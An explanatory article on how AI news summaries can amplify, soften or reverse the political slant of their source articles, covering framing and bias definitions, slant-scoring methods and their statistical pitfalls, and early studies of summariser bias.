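# Partisan amplification in AI summaries: when generated text makes political news more extreme than its source

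## What does it mean for an AI summary to amplify partisanship?

Partisan amplification occurs when a language model shortens or retells political news and the result is further from the political centre than the original. A model might turn a mildly conservative article about a tax bill into a strongly conservative paragraph, or an even-handed article into one that leans to one side. Models also sometimes do the opposite, turning a strongly partisan article into a nearly neutral one.

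Readers see such summaries above search results, in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and through a button in browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Search reaches the most people. In an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 77% of US adults said they come across these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Those figures cover searches on any subject, and the figures for news alone are smaller. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, found that 20% of respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, and about a third of those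 users asked for summaries.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model is a program that predicts text. It receives the article and the instruction to summarise as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings that push the model towards answers people prefer. Some products have the model produce notes before it answers, but the basic procedure determines content and wording together, one token at a time, with no separate stage for listing the article's claims and weighing them.

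Many older summarisers were extractive. They scored each sentence of the article, for instance by its position or by how many of the article's frequent words it contained, and copied out the top few. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences. Chatbots and the summary tools built on the same models are abstractive, though they often copy whole phrases from the article.

An extractive summary cannot contain a loaded word that the article lacks, but it can still mislead through what it leaves out. If an article gives five sentences to each party and the program copies three, all three may come from the same side. An abstractive summary can mislead in the same way, and it can also use loaded words that the article doesn't.

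*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The human-written summary attributed to a study the finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. The model omitted the study and the names of the animals and added a judgement about how serious the affair was, though both summaries can be compatible with the facts.

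### Framing, loaded words and chosen facts

The two meat summaries differ in their framing. The usual definition comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Entman (1993). A writer frames an event by picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so that the text promotes a particular reading. A writer can do this by placing a fact prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. A full frame contains a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, but many frames have only some of these. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American reporting on foreign affairs, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

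Frames work by omission as much as by emphasis. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 deaths. Both descriptions give the same outcome, but each states only half of it and leaves the reader to work out the rest.

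Entman also argued that a reporter can follow every rule of objective journalism and still produce a text with one dominant frame. A few opposing facts scattered through the article do not give readers a second interpretation of equal weight. Likewise, a summary can include a sentence from the other side and remain lopsided.

Framing is broader than partisanship, however. The word "scandal" frames the meat story but favours neither left nor right. Slant is narrower than framing and means how far a text favours one political side through its writer's choice of content and wording. A report on a tax cut might dwell on household savings or on lost public revenue, and each of these frames also helps a side.

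A text can be slanted in two ways, and *In Plain Sight* (2019) by Fan, White and colleagues supplies the standard names for them. Lexical bias comes from word choice. The paper's example is a Fox News sentence about a debate in which the Republican Paul Ryan stood firm against "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". An editor could replace the charged words and keep the meaning. Informational bias comes from including tangential, speculative or background facts that sway the reader's opinion of someone in the story. When Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox News added that several of them were using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but in an article about the report it makes the candidates look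 opportunistic, even if it is worded neutrally.

To find out how common each kind is, Fan and colleagues built BASIL, a dataset of 300 articles on 100 events from 2010 to 2019, with each event covered by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators, who did not know which outlet had published each article, marked every passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about a main figure. They found 1,249 passages of informational bias and 478 of lexical bias, so a summariser that only swapped charged words for plain ones would leave most of these passages unchanged. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded language but still include slanted facts, on purpose or through carelessness. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of the articles, while informational bias appeared throughout, almost half of it inside quotations.

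The counts are somewhat uncertain because two annotators working alone often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, their agreement was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. They settled on final labels only after discussion, often by checking whether another outlet had included the same detail. If it had, the detail was probably relevant to the event. The method also misses omissions, because annotators can mark only what is on the page. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), a later paper that uses the dataset, describes informational bias as selectively including *or omitting* information. Omissions matter for summaries because summarising consists mostly of leaving information out.

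### Putting numbers on the change

Counting biased passages is not enough to measure the slant of a whole text. Entman objected to this kind of content analysis, in which coders add up positive and negative statements as if readers noticed all of them equally. The alternative is to give the entire text a single slant rating, *s*, from −2 (far left) through 0 (centre) to +2 (far right).

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, use this scale to audit 41,331 summaries made by three browsers. They rate both the articles and the summaries with a language model, called a judge model. On a check sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the judge model matched a human annotator's rating 80% of the time, and two human annotators matched each other 79% of the time. Most of the judge model's errors were by one point, so a one-point change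 in a single article could easily be a scoring error, but the pattern over thousands of articles is more reliable.

With a score for the source and a score for its summary, two different subtractions are possible:

Change in extremity = |s(summary)| − |s(source)|

Drift = s(summary) − s(source)

The vertical bars strip off the plus or minus sign, leaving only the distance from the centre. A change in extremity above zero is amplification, and one below zero is attenuation. Drift keeps the sign, so a positive value means a move to the right and a negative value a move to the left. The two measures can disagree:

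| Source | Summary | Change in extremity | Drift | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | Amplification of a right-leaning source |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Introduction: a neutral source gains a slant |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Attenuation |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Reversal: same extremity, opposite side |

Moving from 0 to −1 and moving from +1 to 0 are both one-point shifts to the left, but the first creates partisanship and the second removes it. The move from +1 to −1 is the largest shift in the table, yet the extremity measure does not register it. A more extreme summary should therefore count as amplification only if it is on the same side as its source or the source was neutral. A summary that goes from +1 to −2 is further from the centre than its source, but it reverses the source's slant rather than exaggerating it.

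Averages can hide amplification or drift. Suppose one article scores +1 and another scores −1. A summariser that turns them into +2 and −2 has amplified both, but it looks fair because its average drift is zero. A summariser that turns them into 0 and −2 has pushed both to the left, but its average change in extremity is zero because it softened one article and sharpened the other. For a single article, drift is the signed difference between the summary's score and the article's. It becomes a property of the summariser when the sign stays the same whatever the slant of the source.

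The scale also limits which changes can be measured, because a summary cannot score as more extreme than a source at +2 or less extreme than a source at 0. In the browser audit, the judge model rated 8,381 of the 13,777 articles neutral, so for about three-fifths of the sample the only possible change was toward a more extreme score. Subtracting the scores is also open to a statistical objection, because the five points are ordered labels and the step from 0 to +1 may not be as big as the step from +1 to +2.

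Xia and colleagues avoid both problems by counting how often slanted articles receive less slanted summaries and, separately, how often neutral articles receive slanted ones. By these counts, current browser tools mostly soften political news. But the counts don't show the size of each change, so a shift from +2 to +1 and a shift from +2 to 0 each count as one reduction.

A text's distance from the political centre is also separate from its emotional intensity. An article that angrily criticises both parties can still score 0, and a calm policy essay can score +2. Xia and colleagues therefore use separate scales for anger, fear, negativity and favourability towards each of the two main American parties. A summary that makes a story angrier has amplified its emotion, which may or may not help one side.

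### Opinions and errors are separate matters

Much of the public argument about political bias in AI concerns the opinions that models express. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors showed in a paper that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That finding concerns the models' answers to questions, which often have no source text, and without a source neither subtraction is possible.

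A model's political leaning could affect its summaries, probably by shifting them all in one direction. A left-leaning model, for example, would soften conservative articles and sharpen progressive ones. But a model with no leaning could still amplify partisanship on both sides if it exaggerated the tone of each article. Its summaries of left-wing articles would then be further left than the originals, and its summaries of right-wing articles further right.

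OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, draws a similar line in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Fox News' *'Capitalism at its best'* lists the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's scheme, which include presenting political opinions as the model's own and mirroring or amplifying the user's tone. Another, covering only one side of an issue, comes closest to a slanted summary. The scheme concerns conversations with users, but a summary has an original to check it against, which a conversation may lack.

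People also confuse amplification with factual error. Xia and colleagues test accuracy separately from slant by labelling each sentence of a summary as supported by the article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. Some of the contradictions they found were politically neutral, such as a plural where the article had a singular. A summary can also be slanted without containing a factual error, which is harder to catch. Suppose an article reports that pay rose and employers cut hours after a minimum wage increase. A summary that mentions only the higher pay and one that mentions only the lost hours would both pass the accuracy test on every sentence, but they would give readers very different views of the policy.

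## How can amplification be told apart from a neutral paraphrase?

Subtracting one slant score from another shows that a summary has moved, but it doesn't show which words moved it, and either score may be wrong. An invented news item makes it easier to see what to look for:

> The state senate voted 21–18 on Tuesday to cap rent increases at 4% a year. Republicans said the cap would discourage building. "Builders will go where they are welcome," said Tom Hale, the party's leader in the chamber. The state budget office estimated that construction could fall by as much as 5%, but called the figure highly uncertain. Two landlords who watched the vote said they might sell their properties. Democrats, who wrote the bill, said it would protect tenants from sudden rises. The budget office expects the average tenant to save about $600 a year. The governor has not said whether she will sign the bill.

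This article leans slightly to the right, say +1 on the five-point scale. It has no loaded words, but four sentences give reasons against the cap and only two give reasons for it, and the reporter quoted landlords and no tenants. A neutral paraphrase might read:

> The state senate voted 21–18 to limit rent rises to 4% a year. Republicans said the limit would discourage building, and the state budget office estimated that construction could fall by up to 5%, though it called the figure highly uncertain. Two landlords said they might sell. Democrats said the limit would protect tenants, and the budget office put the average saving at about $600 a year.

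A softened summary might read:

> The state senate voted 21–18 to limit rent rises to 4% a year. Supporters say the limit would protect tenants, while critics say it could discourage building. The state budget office expects the limit to save tenants money and possibly reduce construction.

And an amplified one:

> Democrats rammed a 4% rent cap through the state senate, ignoring warnings that it will cut construction by 5% and drive landlords out of the market.

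If a right-leaning article scores +1, a neutral paraphrase of it should also score about +1, because "neutral" means that the rewording doesn't change the article's lean. A softened summary would score about 0 and an amplified one +2.

### Five tests

| Test | Neutral paraphrase | Softened | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article support each claim? | Yes | Yes | No. Nothing shows that Democrats ignored anyone |
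| Are attributions and hedges intact? | Yes | Partly. The parties become "supporters" and "critics" | No. "Could" becomes "will" and the budget office disappears |
| Are there new evaluative words? | No | No | "Rammed", "ignoring" |
| What share of the argument do critics of the cap get? (68% of the words in the article) | 63% | About 50% | 100% |
| Would the wording survive swapping the parties? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

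The softened summary passes the factual test but still changes the article's balance. The amplified summary fails every test, though real cases are rarely this obvious.

Xia and colleagues automated the factual test for their browser audit. Before the sentence-by-sentence check, a language model rewrote each summary as sentences that made sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names and keeping attributions and hedges. A sentence fails if any detail is wrong, so the amplified summary above, which is a single sentence, would score 0%. The same errors spread over several sentences and mixed with correct ones would score better. An unsupported claim also counts as amplification only if it helps one side. One browser summary added that the Sensex and the Nifty are Indian stock indexes, which wasn't in the article but is true and harmless.

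Attribution needs a separate test because models often get it wrong. Of 163 faulty sentences that an annotator examined for the audit, 51 attributed a statement or action to the wrong person or group, more than any other kind of error. Often the summariser had merged two speakers, crediting both with what each had said separately. If the speakers belong to different parties, this can blur a disagreement or make one of them sound more extreme.

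A summary can favour one side without using loaded words if it drops an attribution and so presents that side's argument as fact. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives examples. They come from a study in which professional journalists rated more than 3,000 chatbot answers to news questions (EBU, 2025). When explaining how President Trump's tariffs were calculated, Microsoft's Copilot repeated the White House's account as if it were undisputed, although several economists had refuted it. In another answer, Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.

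Summaries can drop hedges in the same way. An article in the browser audit reported that Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, and her supporters. According to the summary, he had made none. In an example from the *Toolkit*, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, without mentioning that only 29 of the 219 had enough data to analyse. The omission turns 25 out of 29 into 25 out of 219 and makes the effect look much rarer.

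Evaluative words have to be checked against the source. If the article itself had used "rammed", a summary that kept the word would be faithful, though attributing it would be clearer. The *Toolkit* describes a ChatGPT answer that called Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic" and "flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A reader would blame RTBF for an opinion the model had added.

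Counting the words given to each side's case is an easy way to measure its share of space. The proportions should match the source's, which may not be equal. A Copilot answer in the *Toolkit* drew on a radio debate between two opposing speakers but included the views of only one, a clear failure. But the BBC and EBU also list false balance as an error, which would include giving equal room to a well-supported view and a fringe one. Word counts also don't measure placement. A summary that opens with the critics and leaves the supporters for the last clause can have the right proportions and still favour the critics.

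### Swapping the politicians

The swap test is harder to carry out on a single summary. "Democrats rammed" sounds partisan, but the model might have written "Republicans rammed" about a Republican bill that passed by the same three-vote margin. To find out, someone has to reverse the parties in the article and run the summariser again.

In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) compared summaries of news articles before and after replacing a politician's name. They used 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced Trump's name with Biden's and vice versa, and in further runs used Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. Only the name differed between the two versions of each article, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come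 from how the summariser handled the name.

The experiment's four summarisers date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and were much smaller than current models. PreSumm was extractive, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet were abstractive, meaning they wrote their own sentences. All three abstractive models tended to name Trump less often than they named the other presidents in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less with Trump, which made government decisions look more like his own. Most of the models attached the title "Vice President" to Biden more than to the others, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This is likely because the developers had tuned the abstractive models on news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that period. The summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the politician being named.

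Zhou and Tan explicitly declined to call the summaries "anti-Trump". They measured names and titles, which have no fixed political direction. Omitting Trump's name would help him in a story about a scandal but not in one about a success. Some differences may even be correct, because an article about one president can contain details that are false of another, and a good summariser might react to the mismatch.

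A swap test detects only unequal treatment, so a summariser that exaggerated both sides equally would pass. Detecting amplification therefore also requires comparing each summary with its source.

Later researchers have used the same idea on newer models, though not on summaries. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. They avoided the problem of false details by choosing only sentences that would make sense with any name. For each sentence they calculated the entropy of the labels, a number that is zero if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels spread out. Averaged over the *m* sentences, this gives an inconsistency score:

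IC = (1/*m*) × Σ H(*Yᵢ*)

Here *Yᵢ* is the set of labels that sentence *i* received under all the names, and H is the entropy. An unbiased model would score zero, but none did in any of the six languages tested. The models gave more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative ones to politicians on the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in the larger models. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

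*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a similar experiment with parliamentary motions. Some models changed their vote when the researchers kept the text of a motion the same and changed only the party said to have proposed it. The favourable effects were mostly small to moderate but varied a lot between models and countries.

If a judge model rates a sentence differently when only the name in it changes, some of the slant it measures may come from the name. Researchers can check for this by masking the names and scoring the texts again.

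### Instruments for scoring slant

Applying all five tests by hand takes too long for thousands of summaries, so most large studies use a single score for each text. The score comes from outlet labels, trained classifiers, phrase counts, judge models or human raters.

The simplest method is to label each article by its outlet, using the left–right ratings published by organisations such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. Many articles don't match their outlet's label. In the browser audit, 9,076 of the 13,777 articles came from outlets classed as left or right, but the judge model rated only 5,396 articles across all outlets as slanted. At least 3,680 articles from partisan outlets, or two in five, were therefore rated neutral. The cut-off between categories can also be arbitrary. Xia and colleagues classed outlets below −3.5 on one rating scale as left-leaning, and CNN, NBC News and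 the *Guardian* all scored −3.6. The bigger problem is that a summary has no outlet of its own. If it is given its source's label, the measured change is always zero, so outlet labels cannot show amplification. They are still useful for choosing a varied sample of articles.

A trained classifier scores the text itself. Researchers take a general language model, often RoBERTa, and train it further on articles labelled by slant until it can predict the labels of new ones. If all the right-leaning examples come from Fox News, the classifier may learn to recognise Fox's house style, and a summariser that removes the style will then seem to have removed the slant. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) guards against this by training its classifier on articles that politicians had shared on Twitter and, in one validation test, scoring articles from outlets excluded from the training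 data. It also compares the classifier's scores with an older phrase-based measure and with human perceptions of slant. A classifier that passes such tests on full articles still needs a separate check on summaries, which are shorter and more uniform in style.

Phrase counts are more transparent. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, applies the usual method to the 2021 Congressional Record.

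The researchers work out which words and phrases each party's members favour in congressional speeches, weight each one, and add up the weights in a comment to place it between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative). *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) uses the same approach for newspapers, with pairs of words such as "illegal alien", which counts towards the Republican side.

Anyone can check such a score by looking up the phrases, but the method misses many of the ways a summary can change an article. It cannot detect omissions, and it counts a loaded phrase the same whether the writer uses it or quotes an opponent using it. A score near zero can mean either that the text has no partisan phrases or that it has equal amounts from both sides. The amplified rent summary might well score zero, since "rammed" is unlikely to be a typical phrase of either party in Congress.

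Recent studies rely on judge models because they can take account of context. Xia and colleagues, for instance, instructed the judge to ignore the views of people the writer only quotes and to rate the overall framing. In the best cases, judge models' ratings closely match people's. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). On 250 segments that three trained assistants had also scored, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the human average, and it agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

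Models have done much worse in other tests. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to sort 12,000 articles into left, centre and right, and compared the answers with labels from AllSides. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.22. Part of the disagreement may come from the labels, which are coarse and may follow different rules from the prompt. But most of the models called too many articles centrist, a tendency known as centre collapse, which can distort studies of summaries. If a judge scores a +1 article as 0 and its +2 summary as +1, the summariser will appear to have introduced a slant into a neutral article, when it actually amplified an existing slant.

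A model used as a judge may also rate machine-written text as more centrist than it is. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 continue political articles and then rate the results. It rated about 70% of its own continuations centrist, while two other methods, one based on vocabulary and one on similarity to labelled articles, gave a figure of about 15%. Those methods are crude, so 15% isn't the true figure either, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. Still, the gap is a reason not to let a model grade its own summaries. When Lin and colleagues showed the judge three articles about the same event for reference, its ratings moved closer to those of the similarity method.

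Even the choice of scale affects the scores. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models rate the same 1,700 news sentences on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as using 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, moved 13–15% of the sentences to a different political category. Detailed scoring instructions didn't help. An audit should therefore use the same scale for articles and summaries, as Xia and colleagues did, and repeat the analysis on another scale to see if the result holds.

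Researchers still check other methods against human raters, but raters are slow and disagree with one another. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, compared human labels with those of several models and found systematic differences in what people and models label as slant. So when a judge and a rater disagree, the judge may not be wrong. Raters also have their own politics, which is a reason to recruit them from both sides. They should score the texts without seeing the judge's answer, because a rater influenced by it no longer provides an independent check. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) examines how a language model's labels and explanations influence people who classify news by ideology.

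### How noise can look like softening

An unbiased judge that makes only random mistakes can still produce an apparent trend. Suppose a summariser processes 1,000 articles, 400 partisan and 600 neutral, and never changes their slant. The judge labels every article and every summary, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

Of the 400 partisan articles, the judge labels 360 correctly and 40 as neutral. Of the 600 neutral ones, it labels 540 correctly and 60 as partisan. That makes 420 articles labelled partisan and 580 labelled neutral. Now the judge labels the summaries:

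| Article's label | True slant | Articles | Summaries with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Partisan | 360 | 36 (judge errs) |
| Partisan | Neutral | 60 | 54 (judge is right this time) |
| Neutral | Neutral | 540 | 54 (judge errs) |
| Neutral | Partisan | 40 | 36 (judge is right this time) |

The summariser seems to have softened 90 of the 420 articles labelled partisan (21%) and sharpened 90 of the 580 labelled neutral (16%). The counts are equal, so it does not soften the news more often than it sharpens it. The percentages differ only because fewer articles were labelled partisan.

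The two counts will be equal for any mix of articles. An unchanged article looks softened if it gets one correct label and one wrong one, in a particular order. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance of looking sharpened is the same, so 1,000 articles give 90 of each. But the percentages depend heavily on the mix. With 100 partisan articles and 900 neutral ones, the judge would label 180 articles partisan, and half of those (90) would seem softened. Of the other 820, 11% would seem sharpened.

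For this reason a study should report counts as well as rates. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no labels, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow. Xia and colleagues used it for their two-way measures and a related test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for scales with more points. In their audit, the articles that seemed softened outnumbered those that seemed sharpened by more than three to one, so random error of this kind cannot explain the result.

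Equal counts don't prove that a judge is accurate, however. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets. One of them, Zephyr, correctly estimated the share of hate speech at 43%, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, and these errors canceled out. On tweets about abortion, the models labeled too many as neutral, so they estimated that 28% to 44% opposed abortion when about 68% did.

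*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows how often errors in a language model's labels lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with many combinations of models and prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. In 31–50% of cases, the conclusion differed from the one the correct labels supported, even with highly capable models.

### Why short texts may score as neutral

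The calculation above assumes that the judge has the same error rates on articles and summaries. If it misses slant more often in short texts, the counts will no longer balance. Suppose it still misses 10% of partisan articles but misses 20% of partisan summaries, and nothing else changes. Then 126 articles seem softened and 86 seem sharpened, although the summariser didn't change the slant of any article. McNemar's test would find this difference statistically significant, because it accounts for chance but not for a difference in the judge's error rates between articles and summaries.

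Counting partisan phrases is less reliable for short texts because they contain fewer phrases to count. If a writer uses one recognisable partisan phrase every 200 words on average, scattered at random, an 800-word article will contain four on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 2%. A 100-word summary with the same density will contain half a phrase on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 61%. A phrase counter would score most such summaries as neutral, even though they are as partisan per word as the article.

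In the Reddit study, some authors may have been classed as neutral only because they wrote too little. The study classed 59.4% of authors as neutral, but they wrote only 17.9% of the comments, so slanted authors wrote on average nearly seven times as many comments as neutral ones. The researchers concluded that people with a clear slant are more active. That is plausible, but people who write little also use fewer of the phrases that the study counted.

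Judge models have a version of the same problem. In the browser audit, the prompt reserved scores of −2 and +2 for texts in which bias is "pervasive and central to the framing" and which clearly and consistently favour one side. A four-sentence summary has little room to show consistency, so it may drop from +2 to +1 merely because it is short. Brevity could also make a summary seem more biased, since the prompt treats missing perspectives as a sign of bias and a short text has to leave a lot out. Which effect is stronger would have to be measured.

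A real change in slant can lower the score just as this scoring error does. Lin and colleagues found that in left-leaning articles the slanted sentences tended to come late. A summary drawn mostly from the opening paragraphs would omit those sentences and so be less slanted than the article. Only a control can distinguish this real change from the scoring error.

The most informative control is a set of human-written summaries of the same articles, at the same length, scored blind by the same judge. Suppose 30% of partisan articles seem softened in the model's summaries and 25% in the human ones. Most of the apparent softening would then be an effect of summarizing to that length, and only five percentage points would be specific to the model. To keep their own habits from distorting the baseline, the human writers would need instructions to preserve each article's balance and would ideally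 come from both political camps.

A cheaper control is to score the unchanged articles twice. Any difference between the two rounds is noise, and a real effect has to be larger. A judge set to give its most likely answer may repeat its mistakes, so it is better to use a different judge or a slightly different prompt in the second round. Rescoring can't reveal a length effect, because both rounds use the full article. To test for one, a researcher can cut each article into excerpts as long as a summary, score them separately and compare their average with the score of the whole article. The wording is unchanged, so if the excerpts score closer to the centre on average, length is affecting the scores.

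Xia and colleagues describe none of these controls. They adjust for article length in their statistical models, but that compares long articles with short ones and doesn't show how the judge rates an article against its much shorter summary. Their check against human ratings doesn't resolve this either, because people may also find slant harder to spot in a short text.

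## What did the first studies of AI summaries, headlines and articles find?

The first studies to raise concern about slanted AI summaries appeared between 2023 and 2025. They tested models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-3.5 and early versions of Meta's Llama, so their percentages don't describe current products. Some compared each summary with its source article, while others compared it with another summary, which doesn't show whether it was more extreme than its source.

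### Summaries that changed an article's stance

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P3SUM*, took 500 random news articles and had six systems summarise them. Two were OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the model then behind ChatGPT. The other four were smaller programs trained for summarising. A classifier labelled every article and every summary left, centre or right. (P3SUM is the summariser that the researchers went on to build, which steers each summary towards its article's stance.)

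With all six systems, the summary's label differed from the article's more than half the time:

| System | Moved left | No change | Moved right | Moved two steps, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 23% | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 41% | 45% | 35% |
| PEGASUS | 31% | 45% | 24% | 22% |
| BART | 14% | 41% | 42% | 22% |
| BRIO | 12% | 39% | 49% | 37% |
| T5 | 13% | 38% | 48% | 33% |

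The first three percentages add up to about 104% for ChatGPT and about 96% for BART, so each row must contain an error, but the errors are too small to change the overall finding. In a later test on three sets of articles, the open models Vicuna, Falcon and Llama 2 kept the original stance in 32% to 53% of summaries.

Human-written summaries did no better when Liu and colleagues ran the same check on those in two standard collections, which developers use to train and grade summarisers. The label changed for 57% of the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and for 61% of the one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

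Liu and colleagues concluded that the human summaries have their own bias, which models can pick up. They tested this by showing ChatGPT an article with its human summary and then asking it to summarise the same article. When the human summary was further right than the article, ChatGPT's was more likely to be further right too, and the same happened on the left. But because ChatGPT had been shown the human summary, it may simply have imitated it.

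The human results also suggest that the classifier was unreliable on short texts. In the BBC collection, 38% of the human summaries moved two steps to the right, meaning the classifier labelled the article left-wing and its one-sentence summary right-wing. People are unlikely to have reversed the politics of more than a third of the articles. For the six systems, the article and summary labels matched only 38% to 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the two labels were unrelated and all three possible labels were equally common.

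One of the paper's examples is an article, labelled centre, about the problems awaiting Joe Biden after the 2020 election. BRIO's summary read: "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change." The classifier labelled this summary as right. Liu and colleagues defend the label by saying that the sentence stresses the challenges facing the new administration, but many readers would struggle to find anything right-wing in it.

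Human evaluators looked at the new P3SUM system's summaries of 150 articles and judged that 59% had kept the article's stance, close to the classifier's 54%. This is somewhat reassuring about the average, but it doesn't show that the same summaries passed both checks, and it doesn't cover the six systems in the original audit.

### Why a changed stance is not yet amplification

According to the paper, around a quarter of the summaries drifted "to partisan extremes". But the classifier had no label for extreme views. A move of two steps could only be from left to right or from right to left, which is a reversal. The audit would have recorded the main kinds of change like this:

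| Article | Summary | Recorded as | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centre | One step right | Attenuation |
| Centre | Right | One step right | Introduction |
| Left | Right | Two steps right | Reversal |
| Right | Far right | No change | Amplification of a partisan source |

A summariser that exaggerated every partisan article would therefore get a perfect score for those articles. Introduction, where a summary adds a slant to a neutral article, and attenuation are counted together as one-step moves. These made up 23% to 33% of each system's summaries, so at most a third of the summaries could have introduced a slant, and the true share may be far smaller.

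The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret. Five of the six systems moved more summaries to the right than to the left, but a summary of an article labelled left can only move right. If the classifier labelled most of the articles left, its random mistakes on the summaries would look like a rightward trend.

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring amplification in a separate analysis of articles labelled centre, where any change of label means the summary introduced a slant. BRIO's summaries of these articles leaned right, while those from most of the large language models leaned left. But the published measure is the share of right-leaning summaries minus the share of left-leaning ones, so slants in opposite directions cancel out.

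Liu and colleagues attribute the shift in labels to selection, because the systems reported some of what was in the article and left out the rest. Invented facts probably weren't the cause. On an automated factual test with a maximum score of 1, text-davinci-003 scored 0.84, ChatGPT 0.89 and PEGASUS 0.94.

### Default summaries and partisan ones

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested whether a model's default summaries resemble those it writes in favor of one party. They collected 20,344 articles through Google News on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, most of them from 2022 and 2023. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) each wrote a pro-Democratic summary of every article, a pro-Republican one, and a default one written without an instruction to take a side.

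The researchers then trained two classifiers. One had to tell pro-Democratic summaries from default ones, and the other had to tell pro-Republican summaries from default ones. The difference between their accuracies is the polarization index:

*P* = accuracy(Democratic vs default) − accuracy(Republican vs default)

If the default summaries read much like the pro-Democratic ones, the first classifier will be less accurate than the second, and *P* will be negative. If their accuracies are 55% and 58%, for example, *P* is −3 percentage points.

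The index was negative for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, and its average was −2.83. The most negative values were −9.49 for PaLM 2 on guns and −6.14 for LLaMA-7B on healthcare. Both exceptions came from Vicuna-7B, which scored +1.33 on guns and +0.75 on healthcare but averaged almost exactly zero across all topics.

These differences are small, and they come from classifiers that did little better than guessing. When tested on the model they were trained on, the Democratic classifiers averaged about 55% accuracy and the Republican ones about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the three kinds of summary were often hard to tell apart, even though two of them were partisan. The consistent minus sign is better evidence than any single value.

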